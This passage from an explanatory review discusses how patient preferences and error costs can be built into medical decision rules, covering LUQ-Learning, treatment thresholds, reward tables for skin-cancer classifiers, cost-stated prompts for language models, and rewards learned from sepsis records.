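1. Fit the preference model to all the answers collected in the trial. For each patient, estimate the average weights consistent with her answers so far. In the simulations, the researchers did this by drawing 2,000 possible sets of weights and counting each in proportion to how well it explained the answers.
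2. Fit a model that predicts each final outcome from the patient's history and her second treatment.
3. For each patient, multiply the expected weights by the expected outcomes under every permitted second treatment. Pick the treatment with the highest total and record that total.
4. Fit another model that predicts the recorded total from what was known before the first decision and from the first treatment. Pick the first treatment with the highest prediction.

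If there are more decisions, step 4 repeats for each earlier one, back to the first. Satisfaction at the end of the trial helps fit the preference model, but it can't guide decisions made before it is measured.

The order matters because a trial's raw averages include second treatments that the new rule would avoid. Suppose that after first treatment P, either second treatment gives a utility of 0.60. After first treatment Q, half the patients would get 0.75 from the better second treatment and 0.45 from the other, and the rest would get 0.50 and 0.40. If the trial assigns second treatments at random, Q averages 0.525 and looks worse than P. If each patient gets the better second treatment, Q averages 0.625, which is higher than P's 0.60.

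Zitovsky and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the rule's value approaches that of the best possible rule as the models become accurate. The bound on the shortfall is the sum of the errors in the weights, the predicted outcomes and each backward step, so a better questionnaire won't make up for a trial too small to estimate the treatments' effects reliably.

### When the weights are uncertain

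A dozen answers leave a lot of doubt about someone's weights. For example, a patient choosing between treatments A and B from the start of this section might give answers that suggest a 60% chance that her weight on pain relief is 0.75 and a 40% chance that it is 0.35. The average is 0.59, which is below two thirds, so the standard version of LUQ-Learning recommends B, by 0.564 to 0.518. It would make the same recommendation if her weight were certain to be 0.59.

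The *modal policy* recommends the treatment most likely to be best for her. That is A, which is better if her weight is 0.75, the more likely value. But A would be better by only 0.05 in that case, whereas B would be better by 0.19 if her weight is 0.35. The modal policy doesn't account for the size of these differences, and choosing A gives her 0.046 less expected utility than choosing B. Zitovsky and colleagues derive a limit on this loss from how likely the chosen treatment is to be the best and how uncertain the weights are. For this patient the limit is 0.096, about twice the actual loss.

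The *robust policy* picks the treatment with the highest worst-case score across a range of plausible weights. The designer sets the width of the range. With one standard deviation on either side of the average, the range runs from 0.39 to 0.79. The worst-case scores are then 0.479 for A and 0.486 for B, so the policy recommends B. With one and a half standard deviations, they are 0.459 for A and 0.446 for B, so it recommends A.

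This caution favours treatments with even results. A's two scores are 0.2 apart and B's are 0.4 apart, so a mistake about the weights matters less with A. The robust policy does not protect against a treatment that works worse than predicted, or against a wrong preference model, in which case the true weights may lie outside the range.

Zitovsky and colleagues suggest the standard policy when the preference model fits well and little uncertainty remains, and the modal policy when uncertainty is large and the aim is to suit as many people as possible. They reserve the robust policy for cases where misjudging a patient's priorities could be especially harmful. Asking the patient another question would often be better. If one more answer showed which of the two weights this patient has, her expected utility would rise from 0.564 to 0.594, which is higher than under any of the three policies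 without that answer. The researchers list choosing which preference data to collect as future work.

### The back-pain simulations

The researchers built their main test around the Biomarkers for Evaluating Spine Treatments (BEST) trial, a study of chronic low back pain at twelve US sites with an expected enrolment of at least 600 patients. BEST is a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, meaning it randomises patients more than once. Each patient starts on one of four treatments. Those who respond well stay on it, and the trial randomises the others to an added treatment or a new one, depending on how they responded.

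BEST also collects preference data. Patients answer 12 questions that ask them to choose between two described scenarios, rank three outcomes and rate their satisfaction from one to seven. The trial could therefore supply the data LUQ-Learning needs, but it assigns treatments by randomisation and the patient's response, not by a preference-based rule. Neither Zitovsky and colleagues nor Zhong and Wang report a trial that used such a rule to choose treatments. The results below all come from simulated patients.

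Zitovsky and colleagues simulated 400 trials at each of five sizes and compared LUQ-Learning with three alternatives. One maximised the plain average of the three outcomes, one maximised the patient's last satisfaction rating, and one used every patient's true weights. The table shows how much each method improved average utility over the treatments assigned in the simulated trials. The outcomes range from 0 to 10.

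| Rule | 300 patients | 600 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights known | 0.169 | 0.190 | 0.202 | 0.225 | 0.303 |
| LUQ-Learning | 0.155 | 0.177 | 0.189 | 0.213 | 0.288 |
| Plain average | 0.148 | 0.171 | 0.180 | 0.203 | 0.277 |
| Last satisfaction rating | 0.076 | 0.116 | 0.153 | 0.203 | 0.341 |

At 600 patients, the size planned for BEST, LUQ-Learning beat the plain average by only 0.006. Knowing the true weights would have improved on the average by 0.019, so the questionnaires provided about a third of the possible benefit. The gains varied widely between simulated trials, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The gap between two rules may vary less, because every rule was applied to the same simulated patients.

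In the last column, the satisfaction rule beat even the rule that used the true weights, although the paper's supplement describes the latter as always the best. Using the true weights doesn't guarantee the best result, because that rule still has to estimate each treatment's effects, but the finding needs an explanation.

The plain average's results are harder to explain. In the published equations, treatments raise one outcome by as much as they lower another, on average, and leave the third unchanged. The expected average of the three is therefore 5 whatever the treatment, so a rule that maximises it should gain almost nothing. Yet the rule gained 0.171 at 600 patients. The code or evaluation method may differ from the published description. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the small margins in the table are weak evidence for or against the method.

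In a second set of simulations, treatments no longer had opposite effects and patients faced two to eight decisions. With 600 patients, LUQ-Learning's lead over the plain average grew from 0.019 with two decisions to 0.046 with eight, and its shortfall compared with using known weights shrank from 0.087 to 0.049. Each extra decision added more answers about the same fixed weights. The satisfaction rule did worse with more decisions, falling from 0.673 to 0.506.

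This approach depends on a reasonable model of how weights vary between people. Using 16 times as many patients reduced the error in the estimated weights by 72% when the researchers assumed the right distribution, but by only 7% when they assumed the wrong one. Even with the wrong distribution, LUQ-Learning did slightly better than the plain average. The researchers recommend comparing several preference models on held-out data and checking whether the chosen one can reproduce the pattern of real answers.

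### Comparisons with the earlier method

Zitovsky and colleagues also tested Butler and colleagues' method in a simulation based on a trial of antipsychotic drugs. The simulation had one decision, two outcomes (symptoms and side effects) and ten yes-or-no questions. With 200 patients, LUQ-Learning gained 3.27, the plain average 3.02 and Butler and colleagues' method 2.37. Butler and colleagues' method therefore did worse than the plain average, which ignores patients' preferences.

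The earlier method's larger error is probably weak evidence about the method itself. Its average error in the weights fell only from 0.214 with 100 patients to 0.196 with 1,500, while LUQ-Learning's fell from 0.050 to 0.017. Not knowing which end of the scale is which would produce this pattern. The simulation drew the direction of each question at random, so a fit based only on yes-or-no answers could reverse the whole scale in about half the trials. LUQ-Learning also used satisfaction ratings, which show the right direction. A researcher who knew what even one question meant could have given the earlier method the same information.

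Zhong and Wang's comparison has a different bias. With 300 simulated patients, their method picked the best treatment 87% of the time and Butler and colleagues' method 71%. The best treatment depended on whether two patient characteristics were above or below fixed cut-offs. Zhong and Wang's method builds a decision tree, which can represent such cut-offs exactly, but they tested a version of Butler and colleagues' method that used linear formulas, which can't. With two decisions, three treatments at each and 1,000 patients, Zhong and Wang's method chose the whole sequence of treatments correctly about 92% of the time when the true rule was a tree and the penalty for a wrong treatment was uniform, and 82% when the true rule wasn't a tree.

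Their tree also makes limited use of patients' questionnaire answers. The answers determine how past outcomes count during training, but the finished tree splits patients by their clinical characteristics, so at a single decision, two patients with the same characteristics get the same treatment even if their answers were opposite. LUQ-Learning, by contrast, uses each new patient's answers to recommend a treatment.

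### One patient's reward or everyone's

Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model to people's comparisons of video clips. A model fitted to patients' comparisons of whole courses of treatment could in principle replace the questionnaire, but Zitovsky and colleagues reject this for clinical trials. Each patient lives through only one course, so she has no other to compare it with. Comparing different patients' courses gives a reward for the population, which can't show what an individual patient cares about.

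With treatments A and B, a shared reward can leave some patients worse off. Suppose half the patients give pain relief a weight of 0.9 and half give it 0.3. The average is 0.6, so a reward based on average weights favors B for everyone. Each patient with a weight of 0.9 then loses 0.14 compared with A. More data would make the estimate of 0.6 more precise but would not reduce that loss.

The objection applies to comparing treatments that patients have had, and to fitting a single reward for everyone. Patients can still compare courses of treatment they haven't had if someone describes them, as the 12 scenario questions in BEST do. Researchers could also give a reward model each patient's answers, so that the reward varied from person to person. The model would then resemble LUQ-Learning, with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. The network would probably need far more patients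 than a trial such as BEST can enrol.

Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, similarly contrast methods that reduce all feedback to one reward with those that fit each patient's priorities. They add that SAPP-Q-Learning and LUQ-Learning cannot represent a disagreement between patient and doctor about the same decision. The formula includes only the patient's weights, which makes sense if the choice is hers.

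### What a weighted sum leaves out

A weighted sum treats every improvement of the same size in a given outcome as equally valuable. Going from 0.2 to 0.4 on function counts as much as going from 0.4 to 0.6, even if a postal worker needs at least 0.5 to go back to work. It also assumes that the value of better function doesn't depend on how much pain remains.

Some reasonable compromises will therefore never be recommended, whatever the weight. Suppose treatment C scores 0.5 on pain relief and 0.55 on function. It beats A on function and B on pain relief, and a patient who needs at least 0.5 on both would choose it. But no weight gives C the highest overall score. It comes closest when pain relief has a weight of two thirds, where it scores 0.517 and A and B both score 0.533.

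The sum also doesn't account for risk. A treatment that always gives 0.5 on every outcome has the same expected utility as one that gives 1 half the time and 0 the other half, but many patients would strongly prefer one or the other. Zitovsky and colleagues mention utilities that depend on the spread of outcomes as a possible extension, but the factorisation would have to change because average outcomes would no longer be enough.

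The meaning of a weight also depends on how the outcomes are scaled. If the designer halves all the function scores, A scores 0.6 for pain relief and 0.2 for function, while B scores 0.4 for both. The weight on pain relief above which A is chosen then falls from two thirds to one half. A patient with a weight of 0.6 on pain relief would get A instead of B, though neither she nor the treatments have changed. Zitovsky and colleagues advise putting outcomes on comparable scales, but which scales are comparable is partly a judgement about value. Asking a patient whether pain matters more than function doesn't settle that question, because her answer depends on how much pain and how much function she has in mind.

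Designers can fix some of these problems by changing the list of outcomes. Adding "able to return to work" would account for the postal worker's threshold while keeping the formula a weighted sum. But the designer has to know about the threshold beforehand, and the questionnaire has to ask about it. *Using Patient Preferences to Estimate Optimal Treatment Strategies for Competing Outcomes* (2016), a doctoral thesis from the group behind the first method, proposed learning the shape of the utility from data, using flexible curves that only rise as an outcome improves. Such curves could capture thresholds that nobody listed, but they add parameters to a model that already has 88 in the BEST simulation, for a trial of about 600 patients.

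## Does telling a diagnostic system which errors matter most improve its advice?

The methods in the last section start from a known diagnosis. But doctors often have to act before they know what is wrong, and they may treat a healthy person or fail to treat an ill one. How sure they should be before treating depends on how bad each mistake would be.

Pauker and Kassirer, two American physicians, turned this into a formula in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. Suppose the patient has the disease with probability p. Let B be the benefit of treatment to someone who is ill, measured as the gain in utility over going untreated. Let H be the harm of treatment to someone who is not ill. Treatment then gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p, so it is the better choice when

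p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the *treatment threshold*. If missing a melanoma is ten times as bad as cutting out a harmless mole, H is 1, B is 10 and the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If a mole has a 20% chance of being a melanoma, the expected harm is 0.2 × 10 = 2 from leaving it and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from removing it. The doctor should remove it, even though it is four times as likely to be benign.

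A system that reports only the most likely diagnosis would call this mole benign. Following that answer means removing a mole only when the probability of melanoma is above 50%, which is right only if missing a melanoma and removing a benign mole are equally bad. The doctor doesn't need to know exactly how much worse a missed melanoma is, because removing this mole is the better choice as long as missing a melanoma is more than four times as bad as an unnecessary excision.

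Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much the patient minds the treatment's harms compared with the disease's. Suppose an untreated disease causes a serious complication in 20% of those who have it, a drug halves that risk, and the drug causes a serious bleed in 2% of everyone who takes it. If a bleed and a complication are equally bad, the threshold is 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.2) = 20%. For a patient who considers a bleed three times as bad, the threshold is 60%. Researchers can estimate this weight with the survey methods described earlier.

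According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors have made little use of the formula because its thresholds often seem implausible compared with what doctors do in practice. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* adds that researchers disagree on how best to determine a threshold, and that the right threshold depends on the patient's condition, since withholding treatment harms a severely ill patient more.

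The formula also requires accurate probabilities. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example in which a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is one third. Patients with a 40% chance of disease should therefore count as positive, but an overconfident model puts their chance at 23% and counts them as negative, just as it would with a threshold of 50%. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) makes the same criticism of fixed thresholds and adds that they force an answer in every case, even though a system could abstain when it is too uncertain.

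### A table of rewards

With several diseases and treatments, a single ratio is not enough. A *reward table* gives a number for every combination of what the patient has and what the doctor does. Here is an invented one for a spot on the skin:

| True diagnosis | Excise | Treat locally | Dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0 | −8 | −10 |
| Actinic keratosis (precancerous) | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Benign | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

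Suppose a classifier gives a spot a 10% chance of being a melanoma, 40% of being an actinic keratosis and 50% of being benign. Excision has an expected reward of −0.9, local treatment −1.05 and dismissal −2.2, so excision is best even though melanoma is the least likely diagnosis. If the chances are instead 5%, 45% and 50%, local treatment is best, with an expected reward of −0.65 compared with −0.95 for excision. This calculation extends the treatment threshold to any number of options and requires no training beyond the classifier's.

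Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023), in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, trained a system using a table of rewards and penalties. They started with an image classifier that had learned from 10,015 images to give probabilities for seven diagnoses: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, a precancerous category and four benign conditions. Three expert dermatologists then agreed on a reward or penalty for each of the 49 combinations of true and predicted diagnosis, 42 of which are mistakes. Barata and colleagues argued that missing a melanoma should carry a higher penalty than missing other skin cancers because melanoma has the highest death rate.

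The researchers used Q-learning to train a second, smaller network. For each image, it received the classifier's seven probabilities and the visual features the classifier had extracted, then estimated the reward for each diagnosis. During training, it chose a diagnosis, received the reward from the table and corrected its estimate. Some choices were random so that it also learned about diagnoses it would otherwise not have chosen. After training, it gave the diagnosis with the highest estimated reward.

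In the last section, Q-learning had to work backwards because the first treatment affected what the second could achieve. Here, the diagnosis given to one image doesn't affect the next image, so the network has to learn only the expected immediate reward, which the calculation above gives directly. Consistent with this, Barata and colleagues found that the number of images in each training sequence made little difference.

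Experts wrote the numbers in the table instead of fitting them to comparisons, so this system has no reward model in the sense used so far. No patient's preferences went into the table, which Barata and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They suggest that doctors and patients could draw up tables together.

### What the reward-trained system changed

On 1,511 test images from six countries, the ordinary classifier recognised 61.4% of melanomas and the reward-trained system 79.5%. The images included 171 melanomas, so the reward-trained system caught about 31 more, mostly ones the ordinary classifier had called moles. Sensitivity for basal cell carcinoma rose from about 79% to 87%.

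Average accuracy rose from 77.8% to 79.2%. This seems to be an average over the seven diagnoses rather than over all images, because the number of misclassified images also rose, from 298 to 333. That increase is unsurprising, since a system can score higher under the reward table by making fewer serious mistakes, even if it makes more minor ones.

The reward-trained system also spread its predictions over more diagnoses. Barata and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits when a system puts all its probability on one diagnosis and about 2.8 bits when it divides the probability evenly among seven. Median entropy rose from 0.30 bits for the ordinary classifier to 1.46 for the reward-trained system, and from 1.13 to 1.81 on misclassified images. Barata and colleagues interpret the increase on misclassified images as less overconfidence. But a system can be too confident or too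 hesitant at any level of entropy, because entropy doesn't measure whether diagnoses given a 70% probability are right 70% of the time.

The researchers then tested whether the system helped doctors. In an online study, 89 dermatologists diagnosed lesions from images and chose whether to dismiss, monitor, treat locally or excise each one. They answered first without help and then with the predictions of one of the two systems.

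| | Unaided | With the ordinary classifier | With the reward-trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
| Melanomas recognised | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Best management chosen | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |

Part of the improvement over unaided answers could come from looking at the same image twice. That can't explain the difference between the two systems, because the dermatologists had a second look with both. The mix of images may explain some of that difference. Each batch of ten contained two melanomas, a far higher share than in most clinics, which favours a system that leans towards diagnosing melanoma. In a clinic, the same tendency would produce more false alarms for each cancer found. The study also didn't test the ordinary classifier with adjusted thresholds, so it can't show whether the doctors benefited from reinforcement learning or simply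 from advice that took into account how serious each error would be.

### Would a threshold have done as well?

Barata and colleagues compared the two approaches without doctors in the loop. Ten experts supplied thresholds and reward tables for three situations. In each situation, the researchers also tested the naive rule of acting on the most likely diagnosis.

In the simplest situation, the only choices were to excise a lesion or dismiss it. The naive rule excised 78.2% of the malignant and precancerous lesions, thresholds 88.9% and the reward-trained system 88.0%. For melanoma alone, the figures were 68.4%, 85.4% and 82.5%, and the difference between the last two could be due to chance. In theory, thresholds and the reward-trained system should perform about equally, because both approximate the same calculation.

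In the second situation, local treatment was also available. Of 307 malignant and precancerous lesions, the naive rule mismanaged 21.8% (about 67), the reward-trained Q-network 13.4% (about 41) and the threshold rule 5.2% (about 16). The threshold rule checked diagnoses in order of danger, starting with whether the probability of melanoma was high enough for excision, then the overall probability of malignancy, and then the less dangerous conditions. This order protects against missed cancers by design, while the Q-network had to learn from examples when caution was needed.

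The 5.2% figure doesn't show that thresholds gave better advice overall, because it leaves out benign lesions that were treated unnecessarily. The experts also set their thresholds and rewards separately, so the two may have implied different trade-offs. An expert might excise at a 5% chance of melanoma, which implies that missing a melanoma is 19 times as bad as removing a benign lesion, but write a reward table that makes it only 10 times as bad. A fairer test would derive the thresholds from the reward table and score both systems by total reward.

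The third situation involved 524 patients under observation in Vienna, most with many moles. They had 7,375 lesions, including 55 melanomas, all at an early stage, when many melanomas look like ordinary moles. The choices included monitoring a lesion, which the experts considered acceptable but not ideal for a slow-growing melanoma.

| Rule | Melanomas removed (of 55) | Patients who lost more than three benign lesions (of 524) |
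|---|---|---|
| Likeliest diagnosis | 5 | 2 |
| Experts' median threshold | 14 | 13 |
| Experts' lowest threshold | 27 | 98 |
| Reward-trained system | 34 | 23 |

The reward-trained system would have removed more melanomas than the lowest threshold, and far fewer patients would have lost several harmless moles. It would have monitored another 11 melanomas and dismissed the remaining 10. But it would also have monitored 3,045 benign lesions, about 42% of all the benign ones, and each would need to be examined again.

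The paper does not test why the order reversed, but one likely reason is that this version of the system had information about the whole patient. Barata and colleagues divided each lesion's features by the average across all of that patient's lesions, so the system's advice could reflect whether a mole was unusual for that person. An odd-looking mole is less suspicious on someone whose moles all look odd. Applying a threshold to one lesion's probability doesn't account for this unless the probability already takes the other lesions into account.

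The reward-trained system also had the advantage of learning from this group of Vienna patients. The researchers used 20-fold cross-validation, repeatedly training it on 95% of the data and testing it on the remaining 5%. The thresholds were applied to probabilities from a classifier trained on the earlier image collection. That classifier may have given early melanomas probabilities that were too low, which would explain why even the lowest threshold missed half of them.

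Neither advantage depends on the rewards. The researchers trained the system to maximise the total reward for each patient, but if that total is the sum over lesions, the best choice for each lesion is the same as when lesions are rewarded separately. This would change if the table penalised, for example, a fifth excision more than the first. Measuring how much reinforcement learning contributed would require training a classifier on the same patients, with the same comparisons between their moles, and applying thresholds to its probabilities.

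Barata and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is one suitable method, but not necessarily the best. They also note that changing the reward table requires retraining the system, whereas a doctor can change a threshold immediately. This matters if the values are supposed to reflect the individual patient. When they changed the table's values, the results either barely changed or got worse, which raises a question about what the table contributed. If the decisions had closely followed the stated preferences, a different table should have produced noticeably different decisions.

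### Later work on skin cancer

Other dermatology projects have since adopted reinforcement learning, but not always with rewards based on harm. *A novel multi-agent spatiotemporal fusion framework for intelligent skin cancer diagnosis* gives +1 for any correct answer and −1 for any wrong one, so missing a melanoma receives the same penalty as a false alarm. *Skin-R1* (Liu et al., 2025) builds the structure of a disease taxonomy into the reward. *DermoGPT* (2026) combines correctness, closeness in the classification of diseases and agreement with the lesion's visible features. Closeness between diseases is a poor measure of harm. Melanomas and moles both arise from pigment cells, so a reward based on taxonomy could penalize confusing them only lightly, though this may be the most dangerous mistake.

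No one seems to have published a direct replication of the study with 89 dermatologists. Evidence from clinic patients is also limited for melanoma systems in general. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) found 11 prospective studies with just over 2,500 participants. AI and dermatologists performed about equally well, but many studies had a high risk of bias in how they selected patients.

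### Costs during training or afterwards

The strongest challenge to weighting errors during training comes from research on chest X-rays. Engineers commonly train a classifier with a penalty that counts missed cases more heavily than false alarms. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, compared this with training the same network without the extra penalty and adjusting its predictions afterwards to account for the greater harm of missed cases. They assumed that missing pneumonia was 99 times as bad as a false alarm and scored both methods by that standard. Adjusting afterwards did better in all five training runs and at every stage of training. It also did better on a standard set of everyday images.

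The proposed explanation is that the weighting helps the system choose an answer but weakens its incentive to learn to tell cases apart. A weight of 99 on missed pneumonia rightly leads the system to report pneumonia even when the probability is low. But it also moves the predictions closer together. An X-ray with a 10% chance of pneumonia gets a prediction of 92%, and one with a 50% chance gets 99%. The system then gains little from learning what distinguishes the two, and it becomes worse at judging who is ill.

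This is compatible with Barata and colleagues' results. They trained their classifier to read the images before introducing the reward table, which resembles the two-step approach that Autor and colleagues recommend. Both studies suggest training a system to recognise disease first, then accounting for how serious each error is.

*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) also found little benefit from using costs in training. The study based the cost of misclassifying each case on how clear-cut the case was. For high blood pressure, the cost was the distance from the diagnostic cut-off of 130 mmHg. An ordinary model misclassified 21.7% of people but incurred only 14.8% of the possible cost, because its mistakes tended to be in borderline cases. Giving costly cases more weight in training, or showing them more often, brought no consistent improvement.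 A missed case and a false alarm at the same distance from the cut-off have the same cost, so the study is only indirect evidence about melanoma. It does show that costs can be useful for evaluating a system even when they don't help to train it.

### Stating the costs in a prompt

A language model can be told in words how serious each type of error is, with no retraining. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tried this on written emergency cases from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service. In that test, the service sent only 48% of clear emergencies to hospital and referred about 10% of the other cases unnecessarily.

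Yamin, Kelly and colleagues asked several models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care, and separately for a recommendation. All the models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powers the service, gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency at least 95% of the time. When the prompt said that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, GPT-5-mini referred roughly 50% more of the emergencies to hospital, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

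Much of the original failure therefore seems to have come from how the service weighed the two errors, but not all of it, because using GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught more emergencies at the same rate of false alarms. The researchers couldn't reproduce the service's exact set-up. The evidence is also limited, because only 64 of the 576 cases were emergencies. Those 64 probably come from four stories, since the earlier study made 16 versions of each.

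Models differed in how closely they followed the stated weighting of errors. The researchers used seven ratios for how much one type of error mattered relative to the other, from 1:100 to 100:1, and inferred from each model's decisions which ratio it had applied. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering matched the stated ratio closely across most of the range. Claude models adjusted their decisions in the right direction but not enough, and some models without reasoning hardly adjusted theirs at all.

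Older and smaller models do much worse. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four models to classify 768 women as at high or low risk of diabetes. Raising the penalty for a missed case should make a model answer "high" more often, and raising the penalty for a false alarm should make it answer "low" more often. The researchers tested each model with three wordings of the same instruction, and only 2 of the 12 combinations passed. The two larger models passed with the original wording but failed with both paraphrases. In most of the failures, the answers shifted in the same direction whichever penalty was raised, as if only its size mattered. Yet the researchers could recover both the patient's risk and which error had the larger penalty from the models' internal activity, so the models had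 the information but didn't combine it correctly.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) studied six small models of the kind a hospital might run on its own computers in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. When the models were asked for a direct answer, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probabilities they had stated. Those probabilities also shifted when the prompt mentioned penalties for errors, although the evidence about the patient was the same. Training on worked calculations cut the contradictions to under 2% for three of the models when the penalties were described in a familiar way, but new descriptions still caused more errors. Without training, the models also rarely detected that a penalty was missing from the prompt, so they made decisions that the information couldn't justify.

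A hospital can avoid most of these problems by asking the model only for a probability and applying the cut-off in ordinary software. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues suggest choosing the cut-off from a sample of local cases that clinicians have reviewed, which also corrects for a model whose probabilities are consistently too high or too low. In the earlier example, the overconfident model gave a probability of 23% for patients whose true chance of disease was 40%. If it distorts other probabilities in the same way, a true chance of one third appears as 11%, so a cut-off of 11% on the model's scale would select patients whose true chance is at least one third. The hospital would have to recheck the cut-off whenever the model or the mix of patients changed.

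## Can a reward be learned from medical records without asking anyone?

The methods in the last section needed someone to specify how serious each error was, in a reward table, a threshold or a prompt. Hospitals hold records of what doctors did and how patients fared, and several groups have tried to learn a reward from those records alone. Much of this work concerns sepsis in intensive care. Doctors give intravenous fluids to restore blood pressure and add vasopressors if fluids are not enough, but the right balance between the two is still debated, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

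### Rewards written by hand

The simplest sepsis reward, like the +100 or −100 in the first section, depends only on survival. Designers who want quicker feedback often reward each fall in the SOFA score, which rates how badly the organs are failing. Others use NEWS2, a hospital early-warning score that adds up points for abnormal breathing, oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and consciousness.

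A reward based on these scores can favor an early death over survival. In the version of the NEWS2 reward that Tan and colleagues used for comparison, each four-hour step before the last subtracts the patient's score divided by 20. The last step subtracts 1 if the patient dies and nothing if she survives. A patient who scores 8 throughout and survives after 18 steps has a total reward of 17 × −0.4 = −6.8. A patient who scores 12 throughout and dies at the sixth step has a higher total, 5 × −0.6 − 1 = −4.

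Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) note in *MEDR* that a reward for keeping blood pressure within a set range encourages the use of drugs that raise the pressure directly, whether or not the patient is recovering. They add that designers often make the final survival reward so large that the intermediate rewards have little effect.

Potential-based shaping is a safe way to add intermediate feedback. The designer gives every state a health score and rewards the change in the score at each step, where the score counts as zero once the stay is over. Without discounting, these changes add up to minus the starting score, which no treatment can alter, so the best policy stays the same. The method speeds up learning, but a designer who wants more than survival to count has to change the goal itself.

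### Inferring goals from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain what people did. It has to assume that they acted nearly optimally, because otherwise their actions would not reveal what they wanted. Even then, many rewards fit the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action optimal.

A common version, the maximum entropy model, assumes that people are more likely, but not certain, to follow a trajectory with a higher total reward. If two trajectories are otherwise equally likely and one has a total reward 1 point higher, the model predicts that people will follow that one about 2.7 times as often. This relates scores to choices in the same way as the Bradley–Terry model, but uses what people did instead of what they said they preferred.

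Snoswell, Snoswell and Ye (2024), in *Eliciting patient preferences and predicting behaviour using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this method to 1,026 courses of care at an immunology clinic in Brisbane. Each patient had an upcoming appointment, by video or in person, and either attended or didn't. Care ended when the clinic discharged the patient, removed her from its list or admitted her to hospital. The fitted reward was −0.71 for a pending video appointment and −0.76 for one in person. They interpret the difference as a slight preference for video.

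The clinic, not the patients, chose between video and in-person appointments, and in the model a patient who attended had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching. The reward depended on the kind of appointment and not on whether the patient attended, so attending or staying away could reveal a preference only through its consequences. Clinic experts had estimated those consequences, and different estimates could have produced different preferences. The fitted model predicted slightly more missed appointments by video, whereas an earlier analysis of the same data had suggested fewer. The largest preference for video, among private patients, was estimated from data on eight people.

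The assumption of near-optimal choice is hard to defend here. A patient who misses an appointment because they can't get time off work leaves the same record as one who sees no point in going, so the method treats obstacles as preferences. With doctors, it can treat habits as goals. Liu and colleagues, in their 2020 review, describe a study that inferred a reward from how doctors dosed the sedative propofol. The result suggested that doctors paid more attention to stable circulation and breathing than to oxygen levels. Perhaps they did, or perhaps they corrected low oxygen with the ventilator and had no reason to change the sedative. In either case, a policy trained on the inferred reward would copy their behaviour, including any mistakes that many doctors share.

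### Preferences generated from a goal

Comparing outcomes avoids assuming that doctors chose well. Xu, Kamra and Liu did this with simulated patients in *Treatment Recommendation with Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Two policies treat the same simulated cancer patient for six months, choosing one of four doses each month. A program then compares the two results using a stated goal, such as survival first and a smaller tumour second. A Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into a reward for each month, both policies train on it, and the cycle repeats.

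When survival was the only goal, about four in five pairs were ties because both patients lived or both died. Leaving out the ties gave poor results, since the reward model could then assign different rewards to equal outcomes. The researchers kept the ties and trained the model to give each side a 50% chance of being preferred. Survival reached 31.5%, compared with 27.0% for a policy trained on +1 for survival and −1 for death, and 19.9% for the best constant dose.

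The comparisons contained no more information about what people want than the +1 and −1 did, so the improvement must come from easier training, probably because the learned reward gave feedback every month. Someone also had to state the goal. The simulator could treat the same patient twice, whereas a method that uses hospital records has to compare different people.

### Grading discharge summaries

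Tan and colleagues learned their reward from such comparisons, using a method they call Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded discharge summaries from 1 to 5, and stays with higher grades counted as preferred. The researchers gave the model the parts of each summary that describe the illness, the hospital course and the patient's condition at discharge, along with the length of stay, an initial SOFA score and whether the patient was on dialysis. The model also returned a relevance score from 0 to 1 for how much information the summary contained about sepsis treatment.

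For each pair of stays, training minimises the penalty

w × log(1 + exp(m − (R_better − R_worse)))

where R is the sum of a stay's rewards over its four-hour steps. If w is 1 and m is 0, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry penalty. Here the weight w is the difference between the grades multiplied by both relevance scores. A pair graded 5 and 2 with relevance scores of 0.9 and 0.8 gets a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16. A pair graded 5 and 4 with relevance scores of 0.5 gets 0.25, so it has about a ninth of the influence. The margin m also grows with the difference in grades, which pushes the totals of very different stays further apart.

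Before training a policy, the researchers squeezed the resulting step rewards into the range from −1 to 1 with a curve that flattens at both ends. The curve keeps single steps in order but can reverse the order of whole stays. For example, a stay with step rewards of 3 and 0 has a total of 3, which is higher than the 2.8 for a stay with 1.4 and 1.4. After squeezing on the curve's simplest setting, the totals are 1.00 and 1.77, so the second stay ranks higher. The policy therefore trains on a somewhat different reward from the one fitted to the pairs.

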